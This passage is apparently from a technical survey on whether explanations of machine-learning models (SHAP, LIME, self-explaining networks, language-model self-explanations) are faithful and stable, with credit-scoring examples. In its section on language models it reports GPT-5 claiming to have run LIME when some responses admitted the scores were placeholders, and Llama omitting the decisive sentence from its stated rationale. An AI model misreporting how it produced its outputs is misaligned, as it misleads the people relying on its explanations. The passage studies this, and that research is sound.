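A coin flip already reaches 1. The proof works because the background can offset anything the model does near the applicant. If a model uses only debt, debt's SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. Changing the scores of borrowers with very different debts changes that average, and therefore the SHAP value, without changing the model's scores for applicants with similar debts. Two models can therefore both give debt a SHAP value of 1.2, even though paying off a little debt lowers the predicted risk in one and raises it in the other.

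The worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, they prove that, with suitable background data, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks but failed on others.

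The theorem leaves several routes open. For a linear model, standard attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly, provided the reader takes the reference point into account. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can simply run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, n random queries within a distance δ can detect a sensitivity of size ε with probability:

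1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance of over 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

The result shows that a contribution can't be used as a slope, not that SHAP values are wrong. The value of an EBM term at one point has the same limitation, since the height of a curve doesn't give its direction. But an EBM can display the whole curve, and plotting the SHAP values of many borrowers against their debt can often recover a similar one. The theorem concerns a person who sees only one explanation.

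Later theoretical work has extended the result more than challenged it. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when correlated features are interchangeable, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can at once match every model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. They present this as complementary to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but misdescribe that theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, even though SHAP has both.

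In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if, given what the reader already knows about the model, it narrows the possible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the developer guarantees that the function's slopes and curvature are small. Another way to make an explanation informative is to guarantee that it holds throughout a region around the case instead of at a single point.

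This somewhat supports Rudin's preference for simple models, because it suggests that explanations are most informative about models that were already fairly simple. But the standard is demanding. An applicant who learns the slope for debt knows which way a small change in debt would move the score, even if the slope rules out very little about the rest of the model.

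## Checking that a built-in explanation describes its model

Most faithfulness tests target LIME and SHAP, on the assumption that built-in explanations are already faithful. This is true of additive models and decision trees, because the full list of terms or the path through the tree is the whole computation. However, displaying only the ten largest terms of an additive model can leave out part of that computation.

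In a self-explaining neural network, a network that nobody can read produces the explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts these models into five families, by whether they explain predictions with attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. It describes them as models whose structure reveals the reasons for a prediction, but some structures reveal much more than others.

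| Built-in explanation | What the reader sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Additive terms | Every number the model adds | Nothing |
| Tree path | Every test applied to the case | Nothing |
| Instance weights | The last step of the computation | How the network chose the weights |
| Selected features | The inputs to the final predictor | How the network chose the features, and what the predictor does with them |
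| Feature masks and attention | How strongly each feature passes into a later layer | How the network set the mask, and what later layers do |
| Written self-explanation | A text or a list of scores | The whole computation |

Of the built-in explanations, only the additive terms and the tree path are exact by construction. The others need testing as much as LIME and SHAP do.

### Weights that predict well and explain badly

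An instance-weight network predicts with w₀(x) + Σ wⱼ(x) × xⱼ, and ordinary training only penalizes errors in that sum. With two features, each case has three numbers to set and one equation to satisfy, so infinitely many combinations give the same prediction.

Hammer and colleagues illustrate this with the rule y = x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4), y is 14, the true slopes are 1 and 3, and the two features contribute 2 and 12. But a network could output the weights w₁ = (x₁ + 3x₂) / x₁ and w₂ = 0, which predict y perfectly wherever x₁ isn't zero. At (2, 4), these weights are 7 and 0, and 7 × 2 is also 14. A reader would conclude that raising x₁ by 1 adds 7 and that x₂ is irrelevant, although x₂ contributes 12 of the 14.

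The weights mislead because they change with the input. By the product rule, the true slope for feature k is:

∂f/∂xₖ = wₖ + ∂w₀/∂xₖ + Σ xⱼ × ∂wⱼ/∂xₖ

In the example, w₁ falls at a rate of 3 as x₁ rises. Multiplying this rate by x₁ = 2 gives 6, and subtracting 6 from the weight of 7 gives the true slope of 1. The weight equals the slope only when the other terms of the formula sum to zero.

Hammer and colleagues argue that the penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which Kadra and colleagues added to favour short explanations, encourages such solutions. They are right in general, though the penalty wouldn't lead to the weights 7 and 0, for which it is 7, compared with 4 for the true weights, 1 and 3. The weights 0 and 3.5 also predict 14, with a penalty of only 3.5. For any prediction, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the input with the largest absolute value. The constant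 w₀ acts as the weight on an input that is always 1, so for a case whose standardised features all lie between −1 and 1, the penalty is smallest when the constant supplies the whole prediction and every feature has a weight of zero.

Hammer and colleagues trained a plain multilayer network on 2,000 cases of y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise, then looked at the weights for one test case, with x₁ = −0.10 and x₂ = −0.33.

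| | True value | Original network | With the fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Weight of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Weight of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The correct output for this case is 0.604, and the original network supplied nearly all of it through the constant. Its accuracy did not reveal the problem. With a different network design, TabResNet, the original weights were less misleading (0.49 and 0.70), so how misleading they are depends on the architecture. A single case cannot show how often the failure occurs.

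### How the local fidelity penalty works

One remedy is to penalise the squared difference between each weight and the model's slope. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) had already proposed such a penalty for networks that generate weights for learned concepts. The penalty doesn't control how the network forms the concepts, and *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) found inputs that changed such explanations a lot without changing the prediction. Hammer and colleagues also object to using exact slopes because a deep network's slope at a single point can be mostly noise, and because training on slopes requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory to compute.

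Their local fidelity penalty instead checks whether the weights for one case also predict the network's output for cases nearby. For a case x, it picks a neighbour x′ from the same class and creates an artificial case somewhere on the line between them:

x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), with α drawn at random between 0 and 1

It does this K times and averages the squared gap between the network's real output and the output that the old weights would give:

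penalty(x) = (1/K) Σ [ f(x̃) − (w₀(x) + Σ wⱼ(x) × x̃ⱼ) ]²

In the example, suppose the neighbour is (3, 5) and α is 0.5, so the artificial case is (2.5, 4.5). The network's output there is 16. The weights 7 and 0 give 17.5, a squared error of 2.25, while the weights 1 and 3 give 16, which matches the network's output. Training adds this penalty to the usual loss and the sparsity penalty. Hammer and colleagues set its strength by maximising the average of an accuracy score and a fidelity score on validation data.

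The penalty can correct errors only in directions in which the neighbours differ. If x₂ always rises by the same amount as x₁ among nearby cases, a constant of 6 with weights of 4 and 0 predicts all of them perfectly and gets no penalty. So the weights of strongly correlated features may still be wrong.

Even when the penalty works, it turns the weights into slopes, not contributions. Kadra and colleagues compute attributions by multiplying each weight by its feature's value, which then counts interactions twice, as in the example of the lender's debt and late payments. Hammer and colleagues leave the fair division of interactions to future work, so for now it is safer to read a corrected network's weights as slopes.

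*NIMO* (2025) instead combines one set of linear coefficients for the whole dataset with a neural network that adjusts the explanation for each case. The shared coefficients give the reader a fixed baseline, but the adjustments still come from a network and need the same checks.

### The XAI-Bench results

Hammer and colleagues compared the corrected and original networks on XAI-Bench's artificial data. They also trained an ordinary TabResNet and explained it with LIME, SHAP and random numbers. The table gives averages over ten runs. In these runs, the instance-weight networks also used TabResNet layers.

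| Measure | Data | Better score | Random | LIME | SHAP | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled infidelity | Linear | Low | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Scaled infidelity | Curved | Low | 6.00 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Scaled infidelity | Piecewise | Low | 8.81 | 3.20 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| Faithfulness | Piecewise | High | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
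| Faithfulness (ROAR) | Piecewise | High | 0.67 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Monotonicity (ROAR) | Linear | High | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Monotonicity (ROAR) | Piecewise | High | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Shapley correlation | Curved | High | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Shapley correlation | Piecewise | High | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

The corrected network had by far the best scaled infidelity on the piecewise data, where the labels come from step functions. The ranking measures mostly didn't distinguish between the methods. Random numbers scored best on monotonicity for two of the three datasets, so monotonicity scores are not evidence for any explanation here. The only clear difference in ranking was on the piecewise data, where the penalty raised the correlation with true Shapley values from 0.34 to 0.81, about the same as LIME's.

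Scaled infidelity is ordinary infidelity divided by the variance of the perturbations, so it measures the squared error in the slopes. It therefore penalizes correct contributions, as ordinary infidelity does. It is also almost the same quantity as the fidelity penalty, because both compare a linear extrapolation with the network's output nearby. The corrected network, which had the better scaled infidelity, had therefore been trained to reduce almost the same quantity.

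SHAP values need to be converted into slopes before this measure makes sense, and Hammer and colleagues don't say how they did that. SHAP's score of 0.09 on the linear data suggests that they did convert them, since raw contributions are usually far from the slopes of a linear model. If they divided each value by the feature's distance from its mean, as Ragodos and colleagues did, the conversion may account for part of SHAP's score of 4.38 on the piecewise data.

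The methods also explained different models. LIME explained an ordinary TabResNet trained on step functions, while the corrected network's training favored a smoother function that straight lines fit well. Running LIME and SHAP on the corrected network would show how much of its advantage comes from better weights and how much from a function that is easier to explain. An all-zero explanation would be another useful control, because it would score well on any model that is nearly flat around most cases.

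The score of 0.13 also depends on the TabResNet layers. Corrected networks with three other designs scored 3.45, 3.61 and 2.34 on the piecewise data, roughly what LIME scored on TabResNet. Their Shapley correlations were −0.02, 0.75 and 0.20. The penalty lowered infidelity in every case but didn't reliably produce good explanations of step functions. The penalty worked much better on the linear data, where it raised the plain multilayer network's Shapley correlation from 0.23 to 0.88.

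Earlier results on the same benchmark were quite different. Kadra and colleagues used uncorrelated features and found that the original network tied with KernelSHAP for the most first places. In the same tests, SHAP had a correlation of 0.974 with the true Shapley values on curved data, whereas Hammer and colleagues got 0.09 on that kind of data. SHAP estimates Shapley values and should correlate well with them, so the low score probably reflects the set-up more than the explanations.

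On seven real datasets, the corrected network had an average AUROC of 0.818, against 0.808 for the original, 0.829 for CatBoost and 0.820 for logistic regression. The penalty doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, but on these datasets a lender could have got exact explanations from logistic regression with no loss of accuracy compared with the corrected network.

### How a selector can encode its prediction

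In some classifiers, a selector network takes all of a case's features and passes a few to a predictor network, which receives no other input. The selected features serve as the explanation. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the two networks are trained together, the selector can encode the prediction in which features it passes on, rather than in their values. The explanation can then mislead readers, who will naturally assume that the values led to the prediction.

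*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example in which a selector reads a patient's full record, then shows the predictor the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if a cold is likely. The predictor can ignore the feature's value, because the choice of feature already indicates the diagnosis. The system is as accurate as a model that uses the whole record, but every explanation consists of a feature that is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

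Puli and colleagues call an explanation encoding if the fact that the selector chose certain features gives information about the label beyond the values of those features. If x_v are the values shown and E_v = 1 means that the selector chose the set v, encoding means that for some explanations:

P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v)

Jethani and colleagues found an extreme case with L2X, a method that trains a selector and a predictor together. On images of handwritten digits, the predictor was 96.0% accurate when the selector showed it a single pixel. They then trained a separate model on randomly chosen pixels, so that it couldn't learn to infer the label from which pixels the selector chose. Given L2X's chosen pixels, this model was right only 11.4% of the time, close to chance for ten digits. As with instance weights, a penalty meant to simplify explanations favors misleading ones. They prove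 that, if the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, penalizing the number of features makes it optimal to show at most one.

A subtler kind of encoding leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. Suppose default depends on debt for salaried borrowers and on late payments for self-employed ones, and the relevant feature predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. Half of borrowers are salaried, half have high debt, and half have many late payments, and these three traits are independent. A selector could show the predictor only debt for salaried borrowers and only late payments for the others. The predictor would be right 90% of the time, but the explanation would never include employment.

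Someone who sees only a borrower's debt, without knowing why the selector chose it, can predict the outcome 70% of the time (90% for salaried borrowers and 50% for the rest). The gap between 70% and 90% comes from information hidden in the selection. Jethani and colleagues found this failure in artificial tables with 11 features, one of them a switch. L2X and INVASE, another jointly trained method, selected the switch in only 24% to 62% of cases. Their own method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections and selected the switch in every case.

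ROAR can't detect this kind of encoding. Once the displayed feature is removed, the remaining ones contain no information about default, so ROAR gives the explanation its best possible score. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, uses a separate model trained on random selections of features and averages ln P(y | x_v) over the cases. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if explanations may contain only one feature, one that encodes can still get the highest score among those allowed. In the lender's example, the switching selector scores −0.44, while always showing debt, which rules out encoding, scores −0.61. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, it encoded in the same way as the switching selector on at least 80% of simulated cases.

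In text classification, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also reports deliberately encoded explanations that EVAL-X failed to flag. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the extra information in the selection:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v; y | x_v)

I is the mutual information between the selection and the label, given the values shown, and it is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. With a large enough α, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. Puli and colleagues used α = 20. The test estimates these quantities with trained models, so its results can still be misleading if the estimates are poor.

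Self-explaining networks for graphs, such as molecules, can have a related problem. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls an explanation faithful if it is enough to produce the prediction and necessary for it, and proves that on some tasks the minimal explanations these networks tend to produce have zero faithfulness. Jethani and colleagues warned in 2021 that networks which generate linear weights could encode the prediction in those weights. Hammer and colleagues' near-zero weights, with the prediction in the constant, are a simple example of this.

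### TabNet's feature masks

TabNet is a neural network for tables that makes its prediction in several steps. At each step it multiplies the features by a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1, and processes the result. Adding up the masks gives each feature an importance score. But the layers that set the masks can use all the features, so a mask weight of zero doesn't prove that a feature had no influence.

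*TabNet* (2019), which introduced the network, reports that the masks worked well on artificial data with known relevant features. Some of this data had the same kind of switch as Jethani and colleagues' tables, and there the masks gave weight to the switch and almost none to irrelevant features. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, TabNet gave 43% of the importance to odour, while LIME and two other methods gave it less than 30%. The mushroom result is weaker evidence because, although odour alone is enough for more than 98.5% accuracy, other columns may carry the same information, and an explanation of a model that used those instead should give odour a low importance.

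Kadra and colleagues found much worse results on XAI-Bench. TabNet's faithfulness scores were 0.138, 0.161 and 0.058 on the linear, curved and piecewise data. Random numbers scored 0.004, −0.079 and 0.091, and the instance-weight network scored 0.987, 0.621 and 0.841. Part of the gap may arise because a mask has no negative values. It can't show that income lowers the risk of default, so a measure that compares signed effects will give it a lower score. A fairer test would compare the masks with the absolute size of the contributions.

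*InterpreTabNet* (2024) notes that TabNet's original masks are hard to read because they highlight several features per case, and adds a penalty that makes the masks sparser. It also notes that attention in transformers, another type of network, tends to give most features some weight. Sparser masks are easier to read, but the results for instance weights and selectors suggest that the masks' faithfulness should be tested again after the penalty is added.

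### Equally accurate additive models that disagree

Exact explanations are also limited because each describes only one model. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained additive models with several algorithms on ten classification datasets. The most accurate models had similar accuracy but learned different curves.

Several models were trained to predict reoffending from the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Race had a clear effect in a standard EBM, which works through the features in turn, but almost none in a variant that always updated the most informative feature next. Their losses (a measure of error in the predicted probabilities) were 0.586 and 0.589. Two other additive models of similar accuracy differed on the length of a defendant's stay, which had no effect in one but strongly increased the predicted risk in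 the other. A defendant could therefore get two explanations that differ on whether race mattered, even though each correctly describes its own model.

The contradiction arises because a model can use race directly or get much of the same information from features correlated with it. Chang and colleagues warn that a model that uses few features can look unbiased because it has moved the effect to other features. Such models can also do worse for small groups. Removing race from the EBM raised the overall loss by only 0.1% but raised the loss for Asian defendants by 6%, though the second figure is uncertain because there were only 31 of them.

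Some curves also reveal data problems that others hide. In intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing values of a blood-oxygen measure with the average, 332. Doctors rarely order this test for healthier patients, so the EBM found a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. A model made of smooth curves couldn't represent the drop and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values, even though its terms described its own predictions exactly. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models such as the EBM, which did best at recovering real patterns while using many features.

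### Asking a language model to explain itself

Language models can also classify rows of a table and explain each answer in writing, but these explanations are built in only in the sense that the same model produces them. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on a task where the model decides whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops.

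Teofili and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Along with each answer, the model had to score every field by importance and give a counterfactual, a changed version of the records that would reverse its answer. They compared these explanations with the output of three post-hoc methods designed for record matching: LEMON (which builds on LIME), CERTA and MINUN.

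| Test, on whole fields | Better score | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the accuracy curve as the top-scored fields disappear | Low | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Share of counterfactuals that reverse the answer | High | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.82 to 1 |

The post-hoc methods had an advantage in both tests. CERTA copies values from other records until the model's answer changes, so its perfect score on counterfactuals is guaranteed. The methods that score fields work by changing them and measuring the effect on the answer, much like the deletion test. But the self-explanations were sometimes wrong regardless of how they compare with the post-hoc methods. In 19% to 37% of cases, the change that was supposed to reverse the model's answer left it the same.

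Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had computed their scores. GPT-5's responses usually claimed that it had run LIME and quoted LIME's formulas, but several stated that the numbers were placeholders or came from simple rules. Claude's responses described a rule of thumb and stated that it hadn't run LIME. Llama's responses changed from record to record. With two of the three prompts, Claude's field scores were far less faithful when its answer was wrong.

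Puli and colleagues found encoding in a language model's explanations too. They gave Llama 3 short film reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two. They clearly instructed the model to predict the sentiment and select every word it relied on. In more than 70% of cases, the model behaved like the switching selector, selecting the right adjective but leaving out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

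Self-explanations can still contain useful information. In tests that included tabular data, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help predict a model's behavior on other inputs. Some explanations were highly misleading, and the models' own inconsistency didn't account for most of the errors. Teofili and colleagues also used self-explanations to decide which fields a post-hoc method should examine first. The combined method was nearly as faithful as the full post-hoc search and needed far fewer calls to the model. Newer language models may produce better self-explanations, but these will need the same tests.

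### A checklist for accepting a built-in explanation

1. Recompute the prediction from the displayed numbers alone. A failure means that the display leaves something out. Success isn't enough, because the weights 7 and 0 also pass.
2. Find out what produced the numbers. If they come from a fixed table or tree, the explanation is exact for this model, and only step 7 remains.
3. Decide whether the numbers are meant as slopes or contributions. Check slopes by changing one feature slightly and contributions by replacing it with its reference value. Test correlated features separately as well as together.
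4. Change the features that the explanation omits or scores as zero. If the prediction changes, or the network selects different features, the omitted ones matter.
5. For a selector or mask, train a separate model on randomly hidden features. If it predicts much less accurately from the displayed features than the network does, suspect encoding.
6. Run LIME and SHAP on the same network, along with random numbers and all zeros. Compare them on a measure that the network's training didn't optimise.
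7. Train other models of similar accuracy and compare their explanations. If they disagree about a feature, don't use any one of them as evidence about the world.
8. For a written explanation, make the change that it claims would reverse the answer, and run the model again.

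## Testing whether explanations are stable

Stability tests compare explanations with one another instead of with the model. A researcher can produce explanations to compare by rerunning the method on the same case, altering the case slightly, retraining the model, or switching to another explanation method. Some kinds of explanation are guaranteed to pass some of these tests.

| Explanation | Rerun on the same case | Slight change to the case | Retrained model |
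|---|---|---|---|
| Additive terms or tree path | Identical | Changes where the model's own terms or path change | Can change |
| Weights from an instance-weight network | Identical | Changes as fast as the generated weights do | Can change |
| LIME | Varies with the random artificial cases | Can change, with rerun noise on top | Can change, with rerun noise on top |
| Sampled SHAP, such as KernelSHAP | Varies with the sampled background cases and feature sets | Can change, with rerun noise on top | Can change, with rerun noise on top |
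| Exact SHAP, such as TreeSHAP | Identical if the background data stay fixed | Changes with the contributions | Can change |

### Rerunning the method

Early tests made LIME look unstable and SHAP perfectly stable. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, trained XGBoost models on records of loan applications, hospital patients and factory orders. They explained each prediction ten times and compared the ten lists of top features with this formula:

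stability = 1 − [ (1/d) Σ sᵢ² ] / [ (k/d) × (1 − k/d) ]

Here d is the number of features, k is the length of each list, and sᵢ² is the variance across runs of a marker that is 1 when feature i is on the list and 0 otherwise. Identical lists score 1 and random lists score about 0. One disagreement can lower the score sharply. In the credit example, if each list holds only the top feature, and that feature is debt in three of four runs and late payments in the other, the score is only 0.25.

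SHAP scored 1.00 on every dataset, as TreeSHAP's exact values would. LIME, tested with one model per dataset, scored lower when there were more features: 0.81 on the loan data (134 features), 0.72 on the factory data (162) and 0.20 on the hospital data (274). A fixed number of artificial cases covers the neighbourhood more thinly as features are added, so the line LIME fits to them varies more from run to run.

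*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found much the same on similar data. LIME's stability fell as the records got longer, more so for a neural network than for XGBoost. The datasets on which LIME was stable also often differed between the two models.

Sampled versions of SHAP can give different explanations for the same prediction, despite SHAP's good reputation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* ran KernelSHAP five times per case with 100 randomly chosen background cases, a common setting in SHAP tutorials. For an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, the top feature differed between two runs 4.4% of the time on German credit data, 5.9% on diabetes data and 42.9% on the much larger Give Me Some Credit dataset. For about two-thirds of the Give Me Some Credit borrowers tested, the top feature wasn't the same in all five runs, although the model and the prediction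 were.

The Give Me Some Credit data have ten features, and KernelSHAP had a large enough budget to evaluate all 1,024 feature sets, so the variation must have come almost entirely from the choice of background cases. The attribution values changed little. Across the models tested on this dataset, their average distance from an explanation computed with the full training data was at most 0.01 on the probability scale. But only 6.7% of these borrowers had serious payment trouble, so most predictions were probably low and many attributions nearly tied, which means a small shift could change their order. Such explanations look stable when measured by distance but unstable when measured by ranking, and the ranking matters more to a borrower who receives only the top reasons.

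A confident prediction didn't guarantee a stable explanation either. One German applicant had a 94% predicted chance of being a bad risk, but no feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. One feature, the number of existing credits, ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant in the same data had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

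Five runs are usually enough to show that an explainer is unstable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that stability estimates for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, though on one dataset five runs made the features look better separated than they were. SHAP was almost deterministic on two of the paper's datasets, so high variance between runs on one dataset doesn't imply high variance on another.

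### Altering the case slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed that similar cases should get similar explanations. They measured this with the local Lipschitz ratio, the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the case:

L(x) = max over nearby x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for case x, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. Lower values mean more stability. (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, give the same formula but describe higher values as better, so it is worth checking which way round a published score runs.)

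Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this ratio ignores the model. Two applicants can be close together and get the same decision while the model treats them quite differently, and a faithful explanation should then differ too. They propose three relative measures, each with the same numerator:

relative stability = max over nearby x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / (change in the model or its input)

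All three measures start with the proportional change in each attribution. Relative input stability divides this by the proportional change in the features. Relative representation stability divides it by the proportional change in the network's internal values, which requires access to the network. Relative output stability divides it by the change in the log-odds. Lower values are again better, and all three measures consider only nearby cases with the same predicted class.

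Suppose the applicant's debt rises from 1.5 to 1.6 and nothing else changes. The next table gives the ratios for this single change, whereas the full measures take the largest ratio over many changes.

| Explanation | What changes | Lipschitz ratio | Relative input stability | Relative output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes, original model | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contributions, original model | Debt from 1.2 to 1.28 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
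| SHAP contributions, model with the interaction | Debt from 1.8 to 1.92, late payments from 1.6 to 1.64 | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.45 |

The rise from 0 to 0.8 between the first two rows reflects only the switch from slopes to contributions. Both rows describe the same model, so the rise isn't a reason to trust the model less. The interaction makes the explanation look less stable by the Lipschitz ratio but more stable by relative output stability, because the model's output now moves twice as far.

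Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation should stay roughly constant near a case to be valid there. This requirement is reasonable for a slope meant for use on neighbouring cases, but not for a contribution. They concede that no single value of the ratio is ideal. In their tests, LIME and SHAP explanations were steady for a linear classifier but varied considerably between close neighbours for a neural network.

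Noise from rerunning an explainer can dominate these ratios. If rerunning LIME on an unchanged applicant shifts one attribution by 0.05, that alone produces a ratio of 0.5 when debt changes by 0.1, and a ratio of 50 when debt changes by 0.001. This probably explains some of the odd results in *OpenXAI*, which used tiny perturbations. Its relative output stability scores for a logistic regression on German credit data, on a logarithmic scale, were −0.21 for plain gradients, 11.34 for LIME, 13.88 for SHAP and 14.78 for random numbers. A logistic regression is about as smooth as a classifier can be, so the model is unlikely to explain the scores close to the one for random numbers.

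SmoothGrad, which also relies on random sampling, scored 10.71 there, although Agarwal and colleagues had found it the most stable of seven methods on neural networks. The relative measures can also overstate small changes for any method, because they divide by the original attribution. A change from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as 900% even if nobody would notice it.

A researcher can avoid the first problem by using the same random draws for both cases, or by measuring rerun noise first and counting only changes that exceed it. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured rerun noise when testing how sorting numerical census features into bins affects SHAP and LIME explanations. LIME's attributions changed, but the fit of its local linear model stayed almost constant, so a good local fit does not show that an explanation is stable.

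### When stability is a bad sign

A constant explanation would get a perfect score on every test so far, and default LIME is nearly constant within each bin. But when debt crosses the quartile boundary, from 0.67 to 0.68, LIME's coefficient for debt jumps from about 0.35 to about 1.5, which puts the ratio over 100 even though the model is a straight line. A researcher who tests only small steps around a few applicants could easily miss the jump and conclude that LIME is more stable than the exact contributions. In the 32-dataset benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, LIME also had low sensitivity, but its faithfulness scores were often close to random.

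A wider neighbourhood also buys stability at the cost of detail. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that, for both SmoothGrad and a continuous form of LIME, the Lipschitz ratio is at most:

L = (largest slope of the model) / (2σ)

where σ is the spread of the random perturbations. If the largest slope is 1, the bound is 5 for σ = 0.1 and 1 for σ = 0.5. The wider setting guarantees steadier explanations because it averages over more of the model, including parts that may have little to do with the applicant.

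Whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon may want an explanation that omits that behaviour. A lender that has to explain a particular refusal seems closer to the first case.

### Retraining the model

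Retraining affects built-in explanations as much as post-hoc ones, as with the additive models that differed on the effect of race in the reoffending data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, changing the random seed for training generally altered the explanations more than changing the background cases on the two smallest datasets, but the background cases mattered more on the two largest. A lender with a thousand records may therefore gain little from computing SHAP more precisely, because retraining could easily produce a different model.

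Switching to another type of model usually changes the explanation more. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave a case the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two explanations differed on at least one of the top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common. When one model was linear and the other tree-based, 87.6% differed on at least one. The models still agreed much more than chance would predict, since two random top-three lists drawn from ten features would differ on at least one feature more than 99% of the time and have none in common 29% of the time. In one census example, sex was among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an audit for discrimination could depend on which model the auditor examined.

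Some published disagreements between explanations are smaller than the papers' conclusions suggest. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated credit scores from a known linear formula and trained five accurate models on them. The average size of the SHAP values differed between models, and Li concludes that the data can't determine which explanation is true. However, recent credit inquiries ranked first and length of credit history second in all five models. Only the last two features changed places, and their true values were almost equal, at 24 and 25.

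In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested whether explanations of similarly accurate models fit the models' behaviour. Metamorphic testing counts how often an expected relation between several outputs fails, so it can be done without knowing the correct answer. Both tasks were regression, predicting California house prices and wine quality scores, so the violation rates may not carry over to classifiers. Of the 85 models trained for each task, they kept the 16 for housing and 27 for wine whose squared error was within 15% of the best. They shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount for 50 test cases. The table gives the share of violations.

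| Relation that should hold | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few pairs |
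| Shifting a feature with a near-zero attribution changes little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two attributions are in the same ratio as the shifts they cause | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Spieker and colleagues suggest that when explanations of equally good models diverge, the explainer is often responsible, because the third relation failed so often. The test can't quite establish that, because shifting every feature by the same amount measures something close to a slope, and correct contributions can fail it. In the original credit model, equal shifts in debt and late payments change the log-odds in the ratio 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6, but the SHAP values for the two features are in the ratio 1.2. Exact SHAP values could therefore violate the last relation if the tolerance were tight.

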